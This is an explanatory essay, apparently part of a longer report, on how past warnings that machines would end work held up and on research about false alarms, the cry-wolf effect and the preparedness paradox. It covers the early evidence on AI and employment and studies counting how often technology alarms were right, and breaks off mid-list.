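The power loom was only one cause of the decline in pay. Britain had just 2,400 power looms in 1813, against about 212,000 handloom weavers, yet average pay in the cotton industry fell by a quarter between 1806 and 1815. The war probably explains much of this early decline, along with crowding in the trade, since weaving was easy to learn. Power looms mattered more later. By the mid-1820s each could do the work of up to seven or eight handlooms, and by 1833 there were at least 100,000 of them.

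A count of jobs alone would not have shown the disaster that handloom weavers suffered. Their number rose from 184,000 in 1806 to 240,000 in 1820 and was still about that high in the early 1830s. But their pay kept falling, and they kept weaving because Lancashire had little other work.

| Who | By when | Had machines made them poorer? |
|---|---|---|
| Spinners who became handloom weavers | 1800 | No, many earned more than before |
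| Handloom weavers | 1820 | Yes, though war and overcrowding also cut their pay |
| British workers in general | 1840 | Probably not, but their pay had risen slowly |
| British workers in general | 1900 | No, real wages had more than doubled since 1840 |

A weaver who was 30 in 1806 would have been 64 by 1840, so the last row would have been little comfort.

### Whether wages lagged for decades

*Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) gives the best-known evidence for the second claim. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker in Britain rose by 46% but real wages by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Robert Allen, an economic historian at Oxford, named the earlier period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in the 1840s.

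Allen's explanation is that the new inventions made capital scarce and therefore profitable. The rate of profit rose from about 10% in the late 18th century to more than 20% by the mid-19th. Factory owners saved much of their profits and invested them in more machines and buildings. Once there was enough capital for the new technology, wages began to rise in line with output.

Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, repeated the comparison with newer data and found a smaller gap. From 1770 to 1840, output per worker rose about 1.6 times as much as real wages, whereas Allen's figures for 1780 to 1840 imply a ratio of 3.8. Crafts also found that workers' share of national income rose slightly, from 56% in 1800 to 60% in 1860, while Allen had found that it fell to 44%.

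Workers could keep their share of income while their living standards lagged because they mostly bought things other than what they made. The price of British manufactures such as cotton cloth fell relative to the price of food and other things workers needed. Wages therefore kept up with the value of what the country produced but bought less at the market. On this account, the growing share that went to profits came out of landowners' share, not workers'.

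Crafts also considers what might have happened to wages without new technology. Britain's population grew by 1.13% a year between 1770 and 1820, and in earlier centuries growth that fast would have cut real wages by about a quarter. Instead they rose by 12%, so new technology may have prevented a fall in living standards, even though they improved very little.

British wages probably did lag, since both Allen and Crafts find that they did. Some other historians estimate much faster wage growth, of 35% or 47% between 1780 and 1840, but Crafts sees no good reason to prefer their wage data. It is much less certain that machines caused the lag by moving income from workers to factory owners. Wages can also lag in a modern economy. The MIT Task Force on the Work of the Future (2019) concluded from the previous four decades in the United States that rising productivity does not guarantee gains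 for the typical worker.

### Forecasts that work would run out

The British economist John Maynard Keynes popularised the phrase "technological unemployment" in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He meant unemployment caused by people finding ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. Keynes called the problem a "temporary phase of maladjustment" and was trying to cheer people up during the Depression, though writers often cite the essay as an early alarm. He predicted that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times higher in 100 years, and that people might share out the remaining work in 15-hour weeks.

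Income per head in Britain is now more than four times its 1930 level, so Keynes's prediction about income was good. But he was badly wrong about the 15-hour week. Full-time workers still work more than 30 hours a week, largely because people have used their higher productivity to buy more things instead of taking more time off. Keynes had expected most people's basic needs to be satisfied soon.

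The clearest false alarm came in March 1964, when the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent a memorandum to President Lyndon Johnson. The committee, a group of American academics, writers and activists that included the chemist Linus Pauling, warned that "cybernation", the combination of computers and self-regulating machines, was breaking the link between jobs and income. It said that private industry's own efforts had produced only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million jobs created between 1957 and 1962. It predicted that if cybernation spread to services, as many experts expected, the private sector would see "no significant job creation" in the coming years.

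American private employers added more than nine million jobs between 1964 and 1969, and unemployment fell from above 5% to 3.5%. The government had not adopted the committee's main remedy, a guaranteed income for everyone, so the committee cannot claim to have averted the disaster. Tax cuts and spending on the Vietnam War increased demand for workers, but a war that ended in the 1970s cannot explain why private employment has more than doubled since 1964.

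The committee's mistake was to treat a few years of weak demand as a permanent change. A commission that Congress set up later in 1964 gave a better diagnosis in *Technology and the American Economy* (1966). It blamed the high unemployment of the preceding years on spending that grew too slowly to keep up with productivity and the number of people looking for work. Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2014) quotes the commission's conclusion that "technology eliminates jobs, not work". The commission still took the loss of jobs seriously, and recommended public jobs for people who could not find other work and a minimum income for families.

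In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of computerisation. They and other researchers first judged whether machines could do each of 70 occupations. Frey and Osborne then used those judgements in a statistical model to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations could be computerised. The estimates depended on how much an occupation required things that computers did badly, such as handling awkward objects, being original and persuading people. Occupations with a probability above 70% counted as high risk.

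Frey and Osborne estimated how many jobs it might become technically possible to automate, perhaps within a decade or two. They said they were not predicting how many jobs would disappear, but many newspapers reported the figure as if they were. American employment has since grown by about 20 million, which refutes the newspapers' version. It doesn't refute the original estimate, because employers may not automate a job as soon as they can.

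The estimate had other weaknesses. It treated each occupation as a single unit, although a bookkeeper whose software does the sums may still have to chase late payments. Researchers working for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, looked instead at the tasks that individual workers did and put the share of jobs at high risk at 9%. The ranking is also out of date. Frey and Osborne gave developers of software applications only a 4% chance of computerisation, but software development is now one of the jobs most exposed to AI.

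### Why there has always been new work

A machine that replaces workers can also create jobs. Suppose a machine cuts the labour in a roll of cloth from ten hours to five, and the price falls. If sales rise from 100 rolls to 250, the industry needs 1,250 hours of work instead of 1,000. If sales rise only to 150, it needs 750, but customers may then have money left over to spend elsewhere, which creates work in other industries.

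Jobs also grow in tasks that a machine makes more valuable but cannot do, as they did in weaving when spinning became cheap. People also invent new tasks. According to the MIT Task Force on the Work of the Future (2020), more than 60% of the jobs Americans did in 2018 had not been invented in 1940. The share of adults in paid work rose for most of the past 125 years.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have built these effects into a model in which machines and people compete for tasks. In a very simple version, people do 80 of every 100 tasks and receive 80% of all income. If machines take over ten of those tasks, people's share of income falls to 70%, and their total pay falls unless output rises by more than 14% (0.80 ÷ 0.70 = 1.14). If people also gain ten new tasks, they do 80 of 110, and output has to rise by only 10% to keep their total pay from falling.

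In this model, the new work doesn't necessarily go to the people who lost the old work. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, looked for local losses from industrial robots. According to NBER's *Robots and Jobs in the US Labor Market*, they measured how fast 19 industries had adopted robots in other countries between 1990 and 2007, then worked out which American areas had the most workers in those industries. Using foreign adoption reduced the risk of blaming robots for job losses with a purely American cause.

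"Robots and Jobs: Evidence from US Labor Markets" found that one more robot per 1,000 workers reduced the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. According to MIT Sloan, that amounts to about 400,000 lost jobs, with larger effects in the places that used the robots. The areas most exposed to robots had not been doing worse than others before 1990, so an older decline is a less likely explanation.

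This is good evidence for the first claim. The total number of jobs lost nationwide is less certain, because comparing areas cannot directly measure benefits that reach all of them, such as cheaper cars. Robots did real harm in some manufacturing towns, but they did not bring the end of work closer, since even a loss of 400,000 jobs is less than 0.3% of American employment.

### When new work would stop appearing

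The economist David Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. He changed his mind two years later, after weavers' pay had collapsed. He wrote in a letter that if machinery could do all the work that labour did, there would be no demand for labour.

In the simple model, this happens if machines take the new tasks as well as the old ones. People would then do 70 tasks out of 110, and output would have to rise by 26% to maintain their total pay. If they were left with five tasks in every 100, output would have to rise sixteenfold, and if they had none, no amount of growth would maintain their pay.

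The machines would also have to be cheap. If an AI system can do a job for £2 an hour, employers will not pay a person much more for the same work. But if computing is scarce, they may save it for more valuable jobs. Some customers will want a human nurse or musician even if a machine is just as good. The speed of change matters too, as Keynes's definition implies, because people may lose their old jobs faster than they can train for new ones.

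None of the earlier machines met Ricardo's condition. A power loom could not repair other looms or keep the factory's accounts, so people did that work. The past failure of the third claim is therefore good evidence about machines that do a few things well, but weak evidence about a machine that could learn almost any new job.

### AI and employment so far

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. The forecast includes a group, a size and a date, so we can check it in 2030.

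Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found early signs of trouble for the same group. The three Stanford economists used records from the payroll company ADP to compare occupations by how many of their tasks AI could do. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 16% relative to the least exposed, after allowing for changes that affected everyone at the same firm. Employment of experienced workers had held steady.

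Their revised paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), extends the data to June 2026 and uses a simpler measure. Since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, employment of these young workers had fallen by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grown by about 10% in the rest. Employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81), compared with 15% lower a year earlier on the same measure. Nearly half of the 19% gap comes from growth in the other occupations, so it would be wrong to say that AI had destroyed 19% of these jobs.

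The pattern is consistent with AI being a cause. Firms hired fewer young people but did not dismiss more of them. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, rather than to help them do the tasks themselves. The gap remained when the researchers excluded technology firms and accounted for rising interest rates and remote work.

But Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not say AI caused the gap, and they list good reasons for doubt. Some differences between the occupations appeared before ChatGPT. The gap shrinks when they allow for education, which might mean graduates had other problems, or that AI is best at the kind of knowledge people learn at university. The gap is also larger in the ADP records than in national surveys. The main sample includes only firms that appear in the records throughout, and few of them are small.

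Other studies have found different results. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) cites one that linked exposure to AI with higher employment at the level of whole sectors up to 2024, and another that found less hiring of young workers in exposed industries just after ChatGPT appeared, though some of that decline may have started earlier. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in unemployment among recent American graduates in the summer of 2026, either over time or compared with older graduates and young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but were not looking for one did not change the result.

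Fairlie and Wu's finding rules out a sudden collapse but not a smaller effect. Suppose AI removed the jobs that 5% of new graduates would have taken, and four-fifths of those graduates found other work. Unemployment among new graduates would rise by only one percentage point, which a survey could easily miss. Those who found other work might still be worse off, because it might pay less or teach them less.

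French data point to a similar change in hiring. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues reported in *Generative AI* (October 2026) that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in the occupations most exposed to AI. Fewer contracts were also ending, and total employment at firms that used AI intensively had changed no differently than at other firms.

Some evidence therefore supports the first claim for young people starting out in exposed occupations, though nobody has established how much of their difficulty AI has caused. There is no sign yet that Amodei's forecast is coming true in full, but the period it covers has more than three years left.

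It is too early to judge whether AI will make wages lag for decades. ADP's records show little change in base pay, but Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, found that real wage growth had slowed in occupations that use AI heavily, while employment had not changed. Their result needs checking, both because they work for Apollo, an investment firm, and because the effect was largest among the lowest-paid workers, whose wages had risen unusually fast after the pandemic and might have slowed anyway.

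There is no evidence so far that work as a whole is running out. Total employment at the firms in the ADP sample rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. These figures are only partly reassuring, because total employment is not a good early warning. Handloom weavers' pay had been falling for more than a decade before their numbers stopped growing, so a problem is likely to show up sooner in hiring and pay. The most important question is whether employers give the new tasks that AI creates to people or to more AI.

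## What false alarms and quiet outcomes do to the next warning

After two centuries of warnings that machines will end work, many people are inclined to ignore the next one. They may be right to, but a long run of false alarms doesn't prove that a warning system is bad. If the event is rare, most of even a good system's alarms will be false.

Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening in any given week, and a warning system detects 90% of disasters but gives a false alarm in 5% of quiet weeks. Over 10,000 weeks, we would expect 100 disasters. The system would warn of 90 of them and give 495 false alarms in the 9,900 quiet weeks, so only 90 of its 585 alarms, or about 15%, would be right. Ignoring the system would still be a mistake, because an alarm raises the estimated chance of disaster from 1% to about 15%, and silence lowers it to about 0.1%.

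The operators could require stronger evidence before sounding the alarm. This might cut false alarms to 1% of quiet weeks but also cut detection to 70% of disasters. About 41% of alarms would then be right, but the system would miss 30 disasters instead of 10. The stricter system would protect more people only if people were at least 29% more likely to act on each alarm (90 ÷ 70 ≈ 1.29).

### Choosing a threshold

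LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, tested this trade-off with a game about icy roads. On each of 60 nights, players decided whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000, and failing to salt before a frost cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile if the chance of frost was at least 20%. A computer advised players to salt when the chance of frost reached a threshold, which varied between groups. The table uses figures from LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, and the last column shows what players would have spent by always following the advice.

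| Chance of frost at which the computer advised salting | Nights it advised salting | False alarms | Frosts missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | $56,000 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | $55,000 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | $60,000 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | $70,000 |

Even with the best advice, 64% of the recommendations to salt were false alarms. The 40% threshold produced the fewest false alarms but the highest costs.

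American tornado forecasters face the same choice. About three-quarters of their warnings are false alarms. In recent years they have raised their threshold for issuing a warning, which has reduced false alarms, but they also miss more tornadoes and give people less notice, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*.

False alarms are expensive even if everyone keeps heeding the warnings. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent 234 million person-hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, at an annual cost of $2.7 billion. Forecasters then warned whole counties. They now warn only the area in a storm's path, which spares many people a needless warning without requiring stronger evidence of a tornado.

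### Evidence that people stop listening

In the classic experiments on the cry-wolf effect, the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz told volunteers to expect an electric shock, cancelled the threat, and then repeated it (*Cry Wolf*, 1984). Their bodies showed less fear the second time. Breznitz also reports that in experiments where volunteers could protect themselves, most of those who did so acted as soon as the first of three warnings began, although they had three minutes. If people behave the same way in real emergencies, most of the available time may be lost when nobody believes the first warning. But people with a weaker fear response may still take shelter.

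Tornadoes provide more direct evidence. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings that were false). It adjusted for other differences, such as tornado strength and how much notice people had. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio, a typical difference between areas, was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries.

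Simmons and Sutter's study is the strongest evidence for a harmful cry-wolf effect because it measures deaths and injuries rather than what people say they would do. However, they did not observe whether anyone ignored a warning. Tornadoes that are hard to forecast may also be harder to escape, and no statistical model is certain to account for every such difference. Simmons and Sutter also found that shorter notice raised casualties by about as much as false alarms did, so forecasters could not save lives just by raising the threshold for warnings, which would mean fewer false alarms but shorter notice.

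In the road-salting game, where LeClerc analysed the decisions of 354 students, the effect was moderate. Students whose computer used the 20% or 30% threshold made the choice it advised about 16% more often than students who had no advice. With the 10% threshold, which gave the most false alarms, they did so only 5% more often. Students with the 40% threshold followed the advice no more often than chance would predict, perhaps because it missed so many frosts. They still said they trusted it more than students with the 10% threshold did, so a survey about trust would have been misleading about how people behaved.

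### Evidence that they keep listening

In 1996 the governor of South Carolina ordered almost identical evacuations of the coast for two hurricanes, Bertha and then Fran. Both storms came ashore in North Carolina instead. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter interviewed coastal residents less than two weeks after Fran. In *Crying Wolf* (Dow 1998), they report that 42% had left for Bertha and 60% for Fran, so the first false alarm had not stopped people from leaving. About three-quarters made the same choice both times. For the next hurricane, 21% said they would not leave, most because they thought their homes were safe and only a few because of false alarms.

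Fran was the stronger storm, so it might have persuaded even more people to leave if Bertha had not been a false alarm. The interviews also took place outside shops in two towns, and a single earlier false alarm is a weak test. Dow's one worrying finding was that residents were more than twice as likely to name the Weather Channel as their most reliable source as to name the governor's office. People were still evacuating, but many had decided to leave because of the television forecast.

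Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed about 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States and compared their answers with the records for their counties. On average, people thought 39% of local tornado warnings were false, when about 87% were. Their estimates did not correlate with the actual rates, and people in counties with more false alarms were no less likely to say they had taken action after a warning.

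The survey was large enough to make this null result fairly informative. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that a typical increase in a county's false-alarm ratio reduced the odds of taking action by at most about 8%. The uncertainty is somewhat greater than this suggests, because people in the same county share the same ratio and so are not independent tests of its effect. People may also misremember or exaggerate what they did.

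Lim and colleagues also found that people who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to take action. The meteorological researcher Trujillo-Falcón described the same pattern in NPR Illinois' *Illinois' climate is changing. Should weather warnings change with it?* (2026), and said the cry-wolf effect was smaller than one would expect. This pattern doesn't show that false alarms make people more careful, because someone who takes shelter at every warning has more reason to notice when no tornado comes than someone who doesn't. Trujillo-Falcón's team also found that warning fatigue came less from the number of warnings than from repetitive or ineffective ones.

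### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Breznitz measured fear, Lim and colleagues measured self-reported behaviour, and Simmons and Sutter measured casualties. A change in behaviour too small for a county-wide survey to detect could still cause many deaths if the people who stopped responding lived in mobile homes, which give little protection.

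People also disagree about what counts as a false alarm. Forecasters count a warning as false if no tornado touches down in the warned area, but a resident who sees a tornado pass through the next county may think the warning was good. This helps explain why people's estimates of the false alarm rate were so far below the official figure, and why that figure might be a poor guide to their trust in warnings.

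The number of false alarms matters too, as does whether people can check them. Players of the salting game saw dozens of warnings and learned the next morning whether each was right. Residents of South Carolina went through two evacuations. They could watch on television as the storms turned north, so they had good reason to believe the danger had been real.

But surveys that ask similar questions do not all agree. Lim and colleagues cite an earlier national survey of 804 people in which those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter. The most reasonable conclusion is that repeated false alarms can weaken people's response, but usually much less than officials fear, and that one false alarm rarely does much harm.

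Exaggerating how much false alarms weaken the next warning is itself dangerous. Mackie (2016), in *'Deaf Ears'*, warns that officials may delay a warning or play down a threat because they worry that the public will tire of hearing about it. In 1985 Colombian authorities had weeks of signs that the volcano Nevado del Ruiz might erupt, and a hazard map showing the town of Armero in the path of its mudflows. They did not evacuate the town in time, and about 23,000 people died. The volcanologist Barry Voight later concluded that the authorities had been unwilling to bear the cost of an early evacuation or a false alarm.

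All this evidence comes from warnings about a familiar hazard, usually from the same source. It is much weaker evidence about whether a false alarm over one technology makes people ignore different experts who warn about another.

### When nothing happens

Even when a warning was right, a quiet outcome can also weaken later precautions. Politicians have a reason to neglect prevention if voters do not reward it. In 2009 the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared county-level results of American presidential elections with federal spending on disasters. The president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on relief after a disaster, but not where it had spent more on preparing for one. Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar of preparedness spending prevented about $15 of later damage.

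This fits the preparedness paradox, but it doesn't prove that voters thought the danger had never been serious. They may not have known about the spending. A family remembers getting a relief cheque, but few people know who paid for the drain that kept their street dry. Either way, politicians get few votes for spending on prevention.

In experiments published in 2008, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found more direct evidence that people mistake luck for safety. People judged a manager whose space mission had escaped failure by luck almost as favourably as one whose mission had gone smoothly. In another task, people decided whether to drive a Mars rover through dangerous weather. Those who knew of earlier near misses were more willing to take the risk, although everyone had the same information about the chance of failure.

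A near miss can be a good reason to feel safer if nobody knows the odds. A bridge that has survived 100 storms is probably stronger than an untested one. But if a die is known to be fair, surviving one roll doesn't change the odds on the next. The players had been told the odds, so their extra confidence was a mistake. NASA made a similar but more complicated mistake with the space shuttle. Pieces of insulating foam had broken off and hit the shuttle on many flights without causing a disaster, and managers came to treat this as a maintenance problem. In 2003 a piece of foam made a hole in Columbia's wing, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven astronauts.

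Later experiments by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin suggest that the way a near miss is described affects how cautious people become. People became complacent when they heard only that a hurricane had done no damage, but were more cautious when the description also made clear how close it had come to causing harm.

### The French mask stockpile

People often cite France as a country that let its mask stockpile shrink because an earlier precaution had looked foolish. In 2009 the government held about a billion surgical masks and several hundred million FFP2 masks, which fit closely and filter out fine particles. Critics then attacked the health minister, Roselyne Bachelot, for buying far more H1N1 vaccine than the country used. When COVID-19 arrived in early 2020, the government had about 117 million surgical masks for adults and no usable reserve of FFP2 masks.

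The criticism probably made it harder to defend spending on another pandemic, but the timing shows that it was not the only reason the government stopped replacing expired FFP2 masks in the early 2010s. In 2011, experts recommended the masks mainly for health workers at particular risk, and guidance in 2013 made employers responsible for supplying their own staff. Many hospitals did not build up large stocks, and no one in central government made sure they did.

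The stock of surgical masks lasted much longer. The state still had more than 600 million for adults at the end of 2017, seven years after the vaccine controversy. Tests in 2018 found that most of the old masks did not meet current standards. Officials began destroying them and ordered only 100 million replacements. Criticism of the H1N1 response may have made officials less inclined to order more, but it did not cause the old masks to fail the tests.

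The United States gave out about 85 million N95 masks, which are similar to FFP2 masks, from its national stockpile during the 2009 pandemic and had not replaced most of them by 2020. Americans had complained more about a shortage of H1N1 vaccine than about a surplus. A stockpile can therefore run down without a scandal over waste, because other spending seems more urgent in quiet years.

The French case is also an imperfect example of the preparedness paradox. The masks had done little to make the 2009 pandemic mild, so people who said the masks had not been needed that year were largely right, but it was a mistake to treat one mild pandemic as a guide to the next.

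### How to keep people's trust

Stating the probability has the best experimental support. In the salting game, some players saw the chance of frost as well as the computer's advice. At the 20% threshold, they followed the advice more often than players who saw the advice alone. Their decisions cost an average of $71 a night more than the best possible ones, compared with $130 for the others. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% to reduce false alarms brought no significant improvement.

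Giving a probability can backfire when the danger is unlikely but serious, because people may take a low number as a reason to do nothing. In LeClerc's earlier experiments, players who saw that the chance of frost was around 20% salted less often than players who saw only a temperature forecast, even though salting was worthwhile at that probability. Officials should therefore give the probability with a clear recommendation, and explain that the recommendation depends on how bad the harm would be.

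Less evidence supports saying in advance what would count as success. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* suggests presenting volcano alerts as signs of higher risk rather than predictions of an eruption, because people lose trust fastest when a yes-or-no prediction keeps failing. The proposal is sensible but untested. Officials could go further and announce before an epidemic that they aim to keep hospitals from filling up, and what they expect to happen if people do nothing. If the beds stay empty, critics can then compare the outcome with a forecast made beforehand.

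Explaining a false alarm afterwards also seems to help. Mackie (2023) advises in *False Alarms and Near Misses* that people who understand why an alarm was false will usually respond just as well to the next one. LeClerc cites research on driver warning systems that links tolerance of false alarms to whether people can recognise their cause. People may be more willing to listen to an explanation than officials expect. In the surveys by Lim and colleagues, people reported much more relief and gratitude after a false tornado alarm than during the warning, and no more anger.

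When no disaster follows a warning, officials should explain whether the warning was justified or a mistake. If they evacuate a coast because a hurricane has a 30% chance of hitting it, and the hurricane misses, they can say that they would do the same again. In January 2018, however, an employee in Hawaii sent a false missile alert to phones across the state, and it took 38 minutes to send a correction. Officials there had to admit the error and show that they had changed the system.

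## Counting past alarms: how often warnings were right

When unfamiliar experts warn about a new technology, people cannot check those experts' past warnings, so they often ask how many alarms in general have been right. Researchers' two main counts seem to conflict. In one, 42% of the alarms were false. People sometimes take the other to mean that fewer than 5% were false.

### Mazur's 31 health alarms

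In *True Warnings and False Alarms* (first published in 2004), Mazur (2010) judged 31 American health alarms from 1948 to 1971. They came from a 1977 collection by Edward Lawless, whose team had found more than 200 episodes in which news about a technology alarmed part of the public. Lawless studied 45 of these in detail and meant them to be representative, but he didn't choose them by a strict rule. Mazur dropped those that involved no serious threat to human health, such as a dispute over whether an antique statue was genuine.

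Mazur generally judged the warnings by the current position of bodies such as the National Academy of Sciences, even if some scientists dissented. On that basis, 18 of the warnings (58%) were true and 13 were false.

Where the evidence was inconclusive, Mazur followed the regulators. Nobody knows whether very low doses of X-rays do any harm, but regulators want people to avoid needless exposure, so he counted early warnings about X-rays as true. Six of the 31 alarms were about X-rays, other radiation or radioactive material. If he judged all six to be true, leaving them out would lower the share of true warnings from 58% to 48%. The sample is also so small that, even if it were random, the share of all such alarms that were true could be anywhere from about 40% to 75%.

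Mazur mainly wanted to find early signs that a warning would prove true, and the clearest was its source. Warnings that reached the press from scientists doing ordinary research at a recognised institution were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen campaigners. For example, the warnings about X-ray machines in shoe shops came from scientists who had good evidence and no quarrel with the manufacturers, while early warnings about fluoride came from political activists in Wisconsin who objected to "rat poison" in the water.

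A warning was also more likely to be true if it came alone than if the news was already full of other health threats. This fits Kuran and Sunstein's account of cascades, in which one scare makes people more likely to believe another.

Both signs would have misled people about *Silent Spring*. According to a review of Mazur's *True Warnings and False Alarms* in *Resources*, he notes that Carson wrote as a journalist and citizen, not as a scientist at a research institution, and that her readers remembered the scares over cranberries and the drug thalidomide. Yet she was right about birds of prey and resistant insects. The first sign is also partly circular, because Mazur relied on established scientific bodies to decide which warnings were true, and those bodies may be more willing to accept findings from established institutions.

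Mazur found that warnings that journalists or campaigners had pushed hard were no more or less likely to be true than those that got routine coverage. But 31 cases are too few to detect a moderate difference. If half of them had been heavily publicised, the share of true warnings in the two halves would have had to differ by about 35 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

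All of Lawless's cases had also made the news, so they cannot show how often obscure warnings are right. A reviewer of Mazur's book noted in the journal *Choice* that nobody had made a comparable study of warnings that got little publicity, went unheeded and later proved true.

### The 88 alleged overreactions

For *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts, and found 88 cases in which someone had claimed that regulators overreacted. They counted a case as a regulatory false positive only if regulators had acted and good later evidence showed that the risk was absent. In their 2013 account of the study, Hansen and Tickner list a verdict for every case.

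| Verdict | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The jury is still out | 32 | 36% |
| Real risk | 28 | 32% |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | 13% |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | 8% |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | 7% |
| Regulatory false positive | 4 | 5% |

Two of the four false positives were the 1976 flu programme and saccharin, an artificial sweetener. The United States required a warning label in 1977 because saccharin caused bladder cancer in rats, but scientists later found that the mechanism in rats does not appear to operate in people.

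The third was food irradiation, which kills bacteria and insects with radiation. In 1968 American regulators withdrew permission for irradiated bacon after animals that ate irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. They approved no further uses for many years. Later reviews found the food safe to eat. The fourth was southern corn leaf blight, a crop disease. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it expected the blight to destroy much of the harvest again. The disease returned but did far less damage, probably because the weather had changed.

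Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, called it an excellent idea to test the precautionary principle in this way, but objected that the study had labelled many highly uncertain risks as real. According to Cox, Hansen and colleagues had treated regulators' deliberately cautious upper estimates as true values, taken statistical associations as proof of cause, and counted the lack of a known safe dose as a reason to call a risk real. Under these criteria, a harmless substance could count as a "real risk", which might explain why the study found so few false positives.

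Hansen and colleagues replied in the same journal issue. In a 2013 chapter, Hansen and Tickner accepted that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and said they had tried to make their method open enough for others to repeat. They remained confident that genuine false positives were rare. In the chapter, they did not defend the criteria that Cox attacked.

The cranberry scare supports Cox's suspicion that the study was too reluctant to call an alarm false. Mazur judged the scare a false alarm, but Hansen and Tickner listed it as unresolved. Yet they accepted saccharin as a false positive because the way it causes tumours in rats seems irrelevant to people, and the International Agency for Research on Cancer had reached a similar conclusion about the weedkiller on the cranberries. If half of the 28 "real" risks were also false positives, the number of false positives would rise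 from four to 18, or 20% of the 88 cases.

### Why 4 in 88 is not the rate of false alarms

Even if every verdict were correct, the study would measure how often critics' accusations of overreaction met a strict test. If critics had wrongly complained about another 88 real hazards, the share of false positives would have halved, to 4 in 176, although regulators had done nothing differently. Researchers would have to start with all the precautions that regulators took, or a random sample of them, to find out how often precautions are unnecessary, and nobody has done so.

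The definition also leaves out false alarms that led to no regulation. In 1998 a study of 12 children suggested that the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella might be linked to autism. Large studies later found no link, but in the meantime fewer British parents had their children vaccinated. This was a harmful false alarm, but it does not count as a regulatory false positive because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. Mazur's 13 false alarms did not have to lead to regulation, which is one reason the two results differ so much.

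Two of the four accepted cases, flu and corn blight, were also natural diseases, so they give little evidence about how often people are wrong when they blame a technology.

Hansen and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that worries about false positives are no reasonable argument against the precautionary principle. Their study is better evidence against the people who compile lists of overreactions, because they judged nearly a third of the supposed false alarms to be real risks, including ozone depletion and lung cancer from second-hand smoke. Cox's criticism may reduce that number, but it would not remove those two examples.

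### Collections that choose the answer

Most other lists of past alarms are even less useful for calculating a rate, because their compilers chose cases that supported a particular lesson. The American Council on Science and Health (ACSH) booklet *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*, which covers the cranberry and Alar scares, collects alarms that its compilers considered unfounded. Hansen and Tickner cite it for 28 of their 88 cases and accept only two of those as regulatory false positives. Science News' *Hyping Health Risks* describes a book in which the epidemiologist Geoffrey Kabat debunks cancer scares that had little scientific support. Even if Kabat is right about every one, his examples don't show how many cancer warnings were sound.

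The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* has the opposite bias. Every case study in its first volume (2001) was about a hazard that people had warned of and governments had neglected. The editors asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precaution, but received none that they considered suitable. That is weak evidence that such cases are rare, because a request for examples is not a systematic search. Hansen and Tickner are comparing the results of two different searches when they write that false positives are "few and far between" relative to false negatives.

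Some collections do not explain how the cases were chosen. In *Warnings*, Richard Clarke and R.P. Eddy tell the stories of people who foresaw disasters and consider which new warnings deserve attention. A reviewer on the blog Bayesian Investor (2018) thought Clarke and Eddy were better than average at picking warnings to investigate, but was not convinced that they had explained their method. Without a stated rule, nobody else can repeat the selection or find out which cases they left out.

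Combining the two kinds of collection does not solve the problem. If one book describes 20 foolish panics and another describes 20 ignored warnings, half of the 40 alarms were right, but that share depends only on how many cases each editor chose. Neither book would be likely to include the soybean with a Brazil nut gene, which its developers abandoned after tests revealed the danger, because warnings that people heed early and with little trouble seldom become famous.

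### How to make a fairer count

A fairer count would follow four steps.

1. Fix the sampling rule before looking at the outcomes. For example, researchers could take every health warning that appeared in certain newspapers and scientific journals in a given year, then wait 30 years.
2. Split each alarm into its separate claims, and require the same strength of evidence to call a claim right as to call it false.
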